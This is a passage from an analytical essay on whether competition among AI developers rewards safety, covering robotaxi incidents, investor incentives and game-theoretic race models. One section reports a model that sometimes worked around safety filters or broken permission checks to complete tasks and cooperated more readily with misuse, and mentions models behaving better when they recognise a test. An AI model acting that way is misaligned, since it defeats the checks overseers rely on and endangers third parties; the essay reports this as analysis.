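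Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with drug companies that sponsor medical AI. An example with invented numbers shows why the proof works. Suppose drug A would do a patient 60 points of good and drug B would do 90. Each company values the doctor's choice by how much it helps the patient, plus 40 points if she prescribes the company's own drug or minus 40 if she prescribes its rival's.

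| | Value to the patient | Value to company A | Value to company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes drug A | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Doctor prescribes drug B | 90 | 50 | 130 |

If company A were the only provider, it would steer the doctor towards its own inferior drug. It can't keep doing this when company B is also in the market. The two companies' biases cancel out, so the average of their values equals the patient's value, and any change that helps the patient must help at least one company. In this example, company B gains 110 points if it offers honest advice and wins the doctor over.

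The protection disappears if all the providers share a bias. Suppose the patient would do best with no drug, but every company earns a commission on any prescription. Then no company gains enough from honest advice to offer it, and adding more companies with the same commission would not help. For AI developers, the shared bias might be an interest in having people use their products for as many hours as possible.

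Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as the user's values. They then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to imitate imperfect attempts to copy those values. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52 percent less error than the best single attempt. When the target was real people's film ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent. In simulated markets of up to six providers, the user usually did better than the theorem guarantees, and adding a second provider helped her considerably in most cases. These experiments are deliberately simple, and the rewordings will tend to err in different directions. That variety may well be missing among a handful of real companies that train on similar data and earn money in similar ways.

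The theorem also assumes that the user understands what every model does and draws the right conclusions from its answers. Real buyers have a trial period and some benchmark scores. They can learn which model writes better code, but not which one would fail once in a million uses.

For the wider question of risky conduct, the theorem's most important limit is that it counts only the user's utility, so "aligned" means aligned with her. If she disregards harm to strangers, the providers have no more reason to prevent it than she has, and a perfectly aligned model would give it no weight either. By the same logic, competition would get a fraudster better help as long as the mix of providers included enough who didn't mind fraud.

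### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite self-driving cars as an industry in which the more careful company won. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, as they have with earlier technologies.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road near Phoenix. Uber sold its self-driving project in 2020. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road after another car had knocked her into its path. California took away Cruise's permit to run driverless cars and the company had to recall its fleet, while Waymo kept expanding (Fortune, 2024). General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, is now the leading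 robotaxi company in the United States.

Factors other than safety also contributed to the careful company's success. According to Understanding AI's *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated*, Lyft gave up its own project in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, the year after. Neither project had an accident like Uber's. Self-driving cars cost a great deal and earned almost nothing for years, and Alphabet could afford to wait. Uber might have sold its project even without the crash.

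The victims in both accidents were pedestrians, not customers. Cruise lost its business in San Francisco because a state agency stopped it from operating, and the agency could act quickly because the harm was public and nobody doubted whose car it was. The case is therefore evidence for the effect of visibility and regulation as much as for the effect of markets.

Waymo's record in 2026 is mixed. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites company figures showing 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. If customers reward safety, we would expect a record like this. But Waymo also had trouble on freeways, where it began carrying paying passengers in November 2025. Just before the launch, California state senator Dave Cortese accused the company of taking "a tremendous risk" in its ambition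 to grow quickly, according to *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron).

Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed construction zones more than a dozen times. The company stopped its freeway rides in May 2026, recalled 3,800 cars in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed zone, near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

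Some of this supports the argument that markets reward safety. Waymo stopped in May without an order, and in November it also stopped in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California has no authority. A company with a reputation to protect would do that. The mistake will also cost Waymo money. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, said freeways matter because Waymo needs them to reach airports, which account for "a huge fraction of the value".

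However, Waymo returned to the freeways in July with a fix that didn't work well enough. Nobody outside the company knows whether commercial pressure hurried that decision. The people in most danger were construction workers, who hadn't chosen to use the service, and none of the November incidents on Route 101 injured anyone. Passengers therefore had little reason to leave, and the cars stopped a second time only after a regulator intervened.

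The comparison with robotaxis is weak because harm from frontier AI can be harder to trace to a particular model. A car has a licence plate, and a collision happens at a known time and place. But if a criminal uses several AI models to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which one gave the useful advice, or whether any did.

### Investors and insurers

Investors could discipline a developer even if customers don't. They can vote for more careful directors or sell their shares, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock. They can also sue if the company misleads them about its risks.

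Anthropic's public shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but they have little voting power. Under the share structure Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders can outvote all other shareholders, because they hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote. They keep this control even if they give away most of their stock, as they have pledged to do, and lose it only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

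Whether this makes Anthropic less careful depends on what shareholders would have voted for. If they wanted faster releases to justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the structure protects caution, and Anthropic could put off training its next model in November without asking them. If they wanted more caution than the founders do, they cannot insist on it. Anthropic's structure makes sense only if its founders doubt that ordinary shareholders will reliably protect its mission. That doubt counts against the claim that investors reward safety, particularly because Anthropic is the company that talks most about a race to the top.

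Selling shares is a weak restraint on catastrophic risk, because shareholders can lose no more than they put in. If a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. Shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most that amount, so their expected loss is $15 billion. They gain from any release that they expect to add more than $15 billion to the company's value, even though it would have to bring more than $100 billion in benefits to be worthwhile for society as a whole. The share price is no guide to the risk of human extinction, which Anthropic's filing mentions, because investors have no reason to pay less for a share because of an event that nobody would survive.

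An owner with shares in many companies has a somewhat stronger incentive to favor safety. A pension fund that invests in banks and hospitals as well as an AI developer would lose money if the developer's model helped someone attack those banks or hospitals. But such a fund usually owns only a small part of each company, and its votes would have little influence at Anthropic.

Insurers have a more direct interest in safety, since they pay when things go wrong. They can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it until it improves its testing. This should work for common and moderately expensive harms, such as an agent leaking a client's data, because insurers can learn from past claims how often such harms happen. It should work less well for catastrophes, because there are no past claims to learn from and an insurer can lose no more than the policy's limit, just as a developer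 can lose no more than it owns.

### Harms that buyers cannot see or do not suffer

Critics say the market case has the same limit as the older argument about commerce, because buyers punish only the harms they notice and suffer. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models as pursuing something like apparent success at a task, mostly because of flaws in how developers train them. Customers who judge the work by how it looks will also reward apparent success, at least until the hidden faults cause trouble.

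Mythos 5.1 fits this criticism well. According to Anthropic, the model was less likely than previous ones to ignore explicit instructions or to claim falsely that it had finished a task, faults that annoy customers. But it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which mainly endangers other people. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses that Anthropic monitored, it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to complete the user's task, so the user may have had no complaint.

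One model is weak evidence, however, and the improvement during 2025 suggests the opposite. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely gave answers that could help someone make illegal drugs or plan a terrorist attack, whereas earlier models did so much more often. This change benefits strangers more than customers. Either the market rewards some protection of strangers, perhaps because a scandal frightens business clients, or the companies had other reasons to provide it.

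The best reply to the critics is that buyers can rely on independent testers to find harms they can't see themselves. Most people can't check the wiring in a toaster, but they trust a laboratory that can. Government institutes and nonprofits could do the same for AI by publishing test results, and large customers could refuse to buy a model that fails. This would help with hidden faults that hurt the customer. It would help with harm to strangers only if customers cared enough to pay more or accept a weaker product, as some people do for goods with ethical labels.

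The argument also depends on reliable tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic made its test situations more realistic, which cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of noticing a test by a median of 47 percent. Leike estimates that this awareness explains only a small part of the progress in 2025, at least for Anthropic's models. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. Once researchers can't do that, buyers will learn much less from a good audit score.

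Another reply is that safety work done for customers also protects everyone else. A model that hides its mistakes from a client might hide more serious things from its developer, so a company that trains it to be honest for commercial reasons reduces both risks. This is probably true to a considerable extent, but it depends on how much safety customers will pay for. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but won't arrive without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. A business will gladly pay to reduce its agents' failure rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, but it has little reason to pay for much larger reductions after that, because most of the remaining danger falls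 on other people.

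## The argument that a race rewards the less cautious developer

Competition can lead developers to take risks that none of them wants to take. This can happen even if they all want to avoid disaster and judge the danger correctly, as long as caution takes time and the first to finish gets most of the reward. The argument applies only to precautions that slow a developer down without helping it win, not to the kinds of safety that customers pay for.

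### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two equally able developers race to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is hasty, it wins 80 percent of the time. The winner's AI causes a disaster 5 percent of the time if the winner was careful and 20 percent of the time if it was hasty. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, but if there is a disaster, both get nothing.

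If both are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 95 percent chance that its win is safe, so its expected payoff is 47.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| Expected payoff to a developer | Its rival is careful | Its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| It is hasty | 64 | 40 |

A developer that expects its rival to be careful does better by being hasty, getting 64 instead of 47.5. If it expects its rival to be hasty, it also does better by being hasty, getting 40 instead of 19. So both choose haste and get 40 each, although each would have got 47.5 if both had been careful. Their haste raises the risk of disaster from 5 to 20 percent, and each developer still wins only half the time.

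Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each company thinks it is better off not doing so. A race fits that description only if it leaves safety below the level the companies themselves would prefer, as well as below what is best for society. Companies that don't care about safety therefore pose a different problem, which an agreement among them would not solve.

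The result reverses if haste gives less of an advantage. Suppose a hasty developer beats a careful one only 55 percent of the time. Against a careful rival, haste now yields 44, less than the 47.5 from care. Against a hasty rival, care now yields 42.75, more than the 40 from haste. Both developers will be careful, even though they are just as selfish as before and haste is just as dangerous.

If haste wins between about 58 and 59 percent of the time, each developer does best by copying the other. At 58.5 percent, a developer that switches to haste while its rival stays careful gets 46.8, less than it would get by staying careful. A developer that switches to care while its rival stays hasty gets 39.4, less than it would get by staying hasty. In this game, known as a stag hunt, each developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a credible promise could make both careful.

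### Competitive pressure as a slope

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines competitive pressure in a way that explains these changes. He defines it as the slope of the curve that plots a developer's chance of winning against its investment in winning, with its rival's investment held fixed. If the winner is chosen by lottery, the curve is flat because extra investment doesn't improve a developer's chance. The curve is also flat if one developer is far ahead, and it is steepest when the two are level.

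In the game, haste raises a developer's chance of winning against a careful rival by 30 percentage points in the first case and by 5 in the second. In both cases, it also lowers the chance that a win is safe, from 95 to 80 percent. Haste therefore benefits the developer only if it raises the chance of winning by more than about 19 percent of its starting value, for example from 50 percent to above 59.4 percent.

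Because this condition concerns proportions, a developer that is far behind may still take risks. Suppose a leader wins 95 percent of the time and a laggard 5 percent when both are careful. The leader will never choose haste, because even a certain win through haste would be worth only 80, less than the 90 it expects from being careful. The laggard has almost nothing to lose, so it will choose haste if that raises its chance of winning by just one percentage point, to 6 percent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the same tendency in people who played a race game in pairs. The laggard's haste adds little danger if only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, since the laggard rarely wins, but it is much more worrying if a losing developer's AI can cause one too.

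Dafoe also points out that a race can lead to too much risk even if nobody outside it gets hurt. When one developer improves its chance of winning, it reduces the other's chance by the same amount, so much of their effort cancels out. The problem is worse when outsiders can be harmed, because a developer that ignores that harm would take some excessive risks even without a rival, and a race gives it a reason to take more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates these two causes, the contest for the prize and the share of the danger that each company ignores.

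### The first formal model

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It predates OpenAI and Anthropic, and no team was close to building a powerful AI when it was written. In the model, any number of teams, *n*, compete. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

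A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also makes the races it would have won anyway more dangerous. Since it wins one race in *n*, this costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

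*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this number is more than 1. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, it is 0.2, and four out of five races do.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because each team has less to lose by cutting corners but no less to gain. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and with five teams, any given team usually loses.

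Armstrong and his co-authors' most surprising claim is that knowledge can be dangerous. For bitter rivals with μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful, while a weak one takes more risks. If every team also knows the others' capabilities, the leader always wins, but it has to take enough risk to deter the second team from overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake it, the second team must accept a safety level 0.3 lower than the leader's. A bitter rival will do so if that leaves it any chance of success, so the leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.3, at which point the rival could overtake it only by dropping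 to zero. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

The claim that knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk has exceptions in the model's formulas. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if capabilities are public. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners under those conditions and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

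In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) tested two assumptions that they consider extreme. One is the original model's assumption that a team with even a tiny lead in its score is certain to win. They let luck affect the outcome instead. When luck mattered a lot, public knowledge of capabilities was often safer than private knowledge, because teams that learned they were far apart competed less hard. Teams that learned they were close still cut corners. The danger from knowledge of capabilities therefore depends largely on small leads being decisive.

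They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The risk then grew as the losers' precautions mattered more, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and each team can rely on the others to provide some of the safety. This second result seems more relevant to current developers, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others all have models in use at once, and any of them could cause a serious accident.

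Nobody has measured μ for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. They show which facts would make a race dangerous, mainly how much a developer gains from cutting corners compared with having better researchers, chips and data. If skipping a month of testing matters little next to a two-year difference in skill, the model predicts a fairly safe race.

### How the number of rivals matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes AGI's arrival less likely to be catastrophic.

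The paper's main result is that when a fixed amount of industry resources is split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The extra danger comes from shifting existing money and chips toward speed, not from new firms bringing in more of them.

The paper also finds that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when their number is below a critical level, but that they race above that level too, even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it races, so the firm might as well take part and hope to win.

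Suppose that in the two-developer game, each developer now loses 500 if there is a disaster. A hasty winner has an 80 percent chance of getting 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 500, so even winning is worth −20 on average. If both developers are hasty, each can expect −60. But a developer that quits while its rival carries on hastily can expect −100, because it bears the same risk of disaster without any chance at the prize.

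But the trap holds only if the rival fails to notice that the other developer has quit, or doesn't respond. A rival left alone would have nobody to outrun and so no reason to be hasty. If it noticed and became careful, the loss from quitting would be only 25. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors similarly find that a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should make its competitors slow down as well.

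Their model may also explain why AI executives warn about the technology while building it as fast as they can. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. On this reading, a chief executive who asks for regulation and then releases a model early may not be a hypocrite. But a company that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up would do the same, so the behaviour fits both explanations.

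In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few competitors, extra resources may make development safer, because firms can put more into both safety and speed. At the critical number of firms, this effect reverses, and extra resources may make development less safe.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about extra rivals. It finds that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. Each player in the model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everybody, so whether one happens depends only on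 the loosest player.

A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer. It will loosen them until it matches that rival, so all players have the same restrictions in any stable outcome where they don't randomise. The player that values victory most sets the level, because it has the most to gain from loosening further. If this is right, one reckless company can undo the caution of all the others, and we would learn little about how the industry will behave from surveying the average executive's views.

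How reckless the players become depends on α, which measures how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning. It corresponds to Dafoe's slope. With two players, one that makes its technology 1 percent stronger raises its chance of winning from 50 to 50.7 percent if α = 3, and from 50 to 57 percent if α = 30.

Polborn works out an example in which victory is worth only a tenth as much to the players as a catastrophe would cost them. His formula gives the following chances of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome:

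| Number of players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single player would take no risk, since it would win anyway. Two players who both think a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good may still accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. In Polborn's model, a worse outcome, in which everyone abandons restrictions entirely, is always stable, because a lone careful player can't reduce a danger that the others have already created.

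The two papers reach different answers because they treat the risk of cutting corners differently. In Polborn's 2025 model, a player that goes further than the others endangers itself by the same amount however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to be the one that wins, so the temptation to cut corners shrinks. This assumes that even the most reckless player doesn't value victory more than it fears catastrophe. In Armstrong et al.'s model, adding rivals leaves the temptation unchanged but reduces the danger a team adds by cutting corners, because its precautions matter only if it wins.

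Which of these is more realistic depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the outcome depends entirely on the first very powerful AI, a company that probably won't build it has little reason to spend money on safety. If any widely used model can cause a catastrophe, every frontier company has a reason to worry about its own model. Even so, Polborn's result is not very reassuring about the present market. Moving from two to three leading companies lowers the risk in his example by less than three percentage points, and the gain would disappear if the third company were more reckless than the other two.

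### Ord's objection

In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simple model with few assumptions to argue that racing companies are unlikely to settle at a very low level of safety, and that all of them would have better options. Companies that cut safety work to be first may end up with a disaster, or with another company controlling the AI.

In the two-developer game, evenly matched developers each win half the time, so haste can at most double a developer's chance of winning. A developer will therefore never make a single cut to its precautions that more than halves its chance of a safe outcome, because even certain victory wouldn't make up for the loss. It might accept a drop from 95 to 80 percent, but not from 20 to 5 percent. The same 15-point drop removes a larger share of a smaller chance, so precautions become more valuable as fewer remain.

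A developer that would accept a rival's success has even more reason to stop cutting safety sooner. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a condition for this in a two-player game, based on how much shifting funds from safety to capabilities changes the chances of winning and of a good outcome. Suppose both developers are currently equally safe and, if the winner's AI is safe, first place is worth 100 and second place 50. A small cut to safety funding that lowers the chance of a safe outcome by 1 percent then benefits the developer only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2 percent. If second place is worth 90, the increase must be more than 10 percent.

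Small cuts can add up, however. Armstrong and his co-authors describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. Suppose both developers in the game cut their chance of a safe outcome by 16 percent, end up level again, and repeat this nine more times. That chance would fall from 95 percent to about 17 percent, though no single step would violate the rule about halving. The process stops early only if later cuts give less of an advantage than the first ones. They may well, since a developer will probably start by dropping the tests that take longest and find least, but nobody has shown this for AI.

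In the older model, two bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability reach a very unsafe outcome, with safety below 0.1, only if abandoning all precautions is worth more than five times the largest possible difference in skill. That seems unlikely for two companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on chips and researchers. With ten teams, safety falls that low once abandoning precautions is worth slightly more than the largest difference in skill. Ord's conclusion is therefore much more plausible for a race between a few strong companies than for a crowded one.

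Ord's better options include agreements to publish safety research and a random choice of who drops out. In the two-developer game, the companies could toss a coin and let the winner develop the AI carefully and alone. Before the toss, each would expect 47.5, instead of 40 when both are hasty. But the company that lost the toss could secretly start a hasty project and expect 64 instead of nothing. So companies may not take a better option even when one exists, and some of his proposals would need enforcement.

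Even if Ord is right that the race does not push safety to the lowest possible level, it may still lower safety a lot. In the original game, both developers stop at a 20 percent chance of disaster. That is far from the least safe outcome possible, but it is four times the risk they would have chosen together.

### If second place is worth having

The result of the basic game depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. If hasty developers still beat careful ones 80 percent of the time but second place is worth 58 or more whenever the winner's AI is safe, two careful developers have no reason to become hasty. If second place is worth more than 87.5, care is the better choice whatever the rival does.

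So far, the AI market looks more like one in which second place is valuable. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 59 percent of Anthropic's, but OpenAI was well ahead the year before. The closeness of that figure to the game's threshold of 58 means little, since revenue is not profit and the companies count it differently. Still, neither company was left with nothing, and the one behind had a good chance to catch up.

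People who fear a race expect future competition to be different from today's. A RAND study of whether an early lead in AGI would last describes two views. One is that AGI will spread as earlier technologies did, because rivals can invest, imitate and catch up, so the only question is how long this takes. The other is that AGI may let the leader stay ahead permanently. Companies that share a market comfortably today may still race if their managers believe the second view. To allow for both views, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about rival countries, lets the winner's advantage range from nothing to everything. It argues that self-interest could lead those countries towards a moratorium.

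### If safety doesn't always cost speed

All these models assume that a developer must give up some speed or strength to be safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by exactly one unit. Real precautions vary much more. Some help sell a model, while long tests for rare and dangerous abilities attract few customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition can push firms to spend more on safety.

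The trade-off can also change as technology improves. Suppose someone invents a test that gives a careful developer the same information in a tenth of the time. A hasty developer might then beat a careful one only 55 percent of the time instead of 80, and both developers in the game would switch to being careful without any law or agreement. Armstrong and his co-authors similarly suggest that researchers should favour approaches to AI in which taking risks gains little.

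Cheaper computing power could make a race more or less dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models players who buy inputs for both safety and performance. In this model, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer if performance grows faster than safety as players buy more, and more dangerous if safety grows faster.

### If everyone suffers from a disaster

In the basic game, a disaster is no worse for a developer than losing, which is one reason haste is so attractive. A common objection is that no sane company would risk destroying itself, so suppose that a disaster makes both developers lose something beyond the prize. Once that additional loss reaches about 138, two careful developers have no reason to become hasty. But two hasty developers will also stay hasty until it reaches 700, seven times the value of the prize.

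The second threshold is so high because a developer that is careful alone barely reduces the risk of disaster. When both developers are hasty, the risk is 20 percent. If one becomes careful, the risk falls only to 17 percent, because the hasty rival now wins four races out of five. The careful developer therefore gives up more than half of its expected winnings to reduce the risk by three percentage points.

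Fining only the developer that causes the disaster works much better than a loss shared by both. If its rival is hasty, a developer can cut its own risk of being fined from 10 percent to 1 percent by being careful. Any fine above about 233 is then enough to make care the better choice, while a shared loss would have to be three times as large. But that fine is more than twice the prize, and a company may not have that much money.

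*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AI as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. A greater danger of catastrophe makes this region larger, because a firm that comes second would suffer the catastrophe too. Private liability and sharing the prize both weaken the incentive to be first.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, argues that greater danger can make restraint easier. In its model, each side chooses whether to build a superintelligence. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. If loss of control is unlikely, each side wants to build regardless of what the other does. Above a certain probability, each wants to build only if the other does, as in a stag hunt. That threshold is 10 percent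 if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates at least that high.

These two conclusions depend on whether the danger disappears if everyone holds back. In the blog post, it does, so a greater danger makes mutual restraint more valuable. If a company is sure that a rival will build the AI anyway, its own restraint saves almost nobody, and it may think its best hope is to win. This is the replacement argument, which can be self-fulfilling because each company that acts on it gives the others a reason to do the same.

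Leading executives' public statements suggest that they believe they are in a stag hunt. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm facing high risk wants to stop only if its rival does. The paper reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so". Amodei agreed. These answers committed neither man to anything, since nobody was offering a pause. And if Polborn is right that the most reckless player sets the level of risk, agreement between these two would not be enough.

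Whether companies hold back also depends on their estimates of the danger, which can be badly wrong. Polborn recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists feared an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that he had at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the scientists had used the wrong model. Scientists did use a wrong model for an early hydrogen bomb, which exploded with two and a half times the force they had calculated.

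The same history also suggests that rivalry is not the only cause of risky conduct. The bomb's builders began out of fear that Germany would build one first, but Emery and colleagues note that they kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

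## The argument that the effect depends on market conditions

Competition can reward either careful or careless companies. Several economists have argued that the outcome depends on practical details of the market, such as whether carelessness saves money, whether customers find out about it and whether prices can change.

### When misconduct cuts costs

Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. His five examples are child labour, bribery, very high executive pay, manipulated earnings and universities' commercial ventures. In most of them, the misconduct lowers a company's costs, so the company can cut its prices and its rivals have to match them.

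A hypothetical shoemaker earns $100,000 a year and could earn $130,000 by hiring children. He refuses because he thinks child labour is wrong. Then his rivals hire children and prices fall, so that he would earn $20,000 without child labour and $50,000 with it. Refusing still costs him $30,000, but this is now more than half of what he could earn. Shleifer assumes that ethical conduct is like most goods, in that people buy less of it when they become poorer. The shoemaker may therefore start hiring children even though he is no greedier than before.

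The argument applies only to misconduct that gives a company an advantage. An importer who bribes a customs officer to reduce a tariff can undercut honest importers, which puts pressure on them to pay bribes too. If the officer instead demands a bribe on top of the full tariff, the importer's costs rise, and the importer has a reason to complain to the police. AI developers are therefore under the most pressure to skip slow tests for rare dangers that customers never notice.

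Shleifer's example of manipulated earnings is the closest to AI. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, many young companies paid their bills by selling shares, and some might not have survived if honest accounts had lowered their share price. Frontier developers also depend on investors' expectations, which could tempt them to exaggerate their models' abilities or play down the risks, though Shleifer's essay supports this only by analogy.

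He doubts that markets will correct such problems by themselves. Most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who made them, and an honest company may go bankrupt before public opinion changes. Moral pressure works better on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, which can charge more because of its brand. If he is right, campaigners will have more success with a developer that is comfortably ahead than with one struggling to survive.

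Shleifer is more optimistic about the long run. He argues that competition makes societies richer, and that richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, through law enforcement and what people choose to buy. This argument is plausible for child labour, which a country can reduce over several generations, but less reassuring for a technology that might cause a disaster within a few years. His essay relies on reasoning and examples and does not measure how much misconduct competition causes.

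### The replacement argument

In *Incentives and Ethics* (2019), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole start from a common excuse for misconduct: "If I don't do it, someone else will". Arms dealers use it, as do doctors who overprescribe opioids and athletes who take banned drugs. They accept that this replacement argument is logical for anyone who judges an action by its consequences. But whether it is true depends on what other suppliers do.

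*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) contains a simple example, presented with numbers added here. Two companies share 100 customers and earn $10 from each. Regulators fix the price, and customers prefer a version of the product that harms other people.

If both companies sell the harmless version, each has 50 customers. A company that switches to the harmful version takes the other 50 and earns an extra $500, but now all 100 customers have the harmful product. Its owner won't switch if preventing that harm is worth more than $500 to him. He can't say the harm would happen anyway, because his rival is selling the harmless version.

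If both companies already sell the harmful version, an owner who switches to the harmless one loses all his customers to his rival. He gives up $500 and prevents no harm, so he has no reason to switch alone, however much he cares about the victims. Both situations are stable, so two industries with equally decent owners can end up with very different standards.

The excuse is also weaker when customers don't all move to a rival. If 30 of the owner's 50 customers switched and the other 20 did without, his refusal would prevent the harm from 20 sales. Similarly, an AI developer's excuse is weaker when a criminal whom its model refuses can't get equally good help elsewhere. If no other model can help, the refusal works until a rival catches up.

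### Why more competition may change nothing

Surprisingly, Dewatripont and Tirole's main result is that more competition often has no effect on ethical standards. A company under pressure to win customers could lower its price instead of cutting corners.

Suppose a developer could attract the same number of new users by cutting its price by $2 or by weakening a safeguard. The price cut costs the developer $2 per user, while weakening the safeguard costs no money but causes harm that troubles its managers. If they would pay more than $2 per user to avoid that harm, they will cut the price; if less, they will weaken the safeguard. Fiercer competition makes it more urgent to do one or the other, but it doesn't change which the managers prefer.

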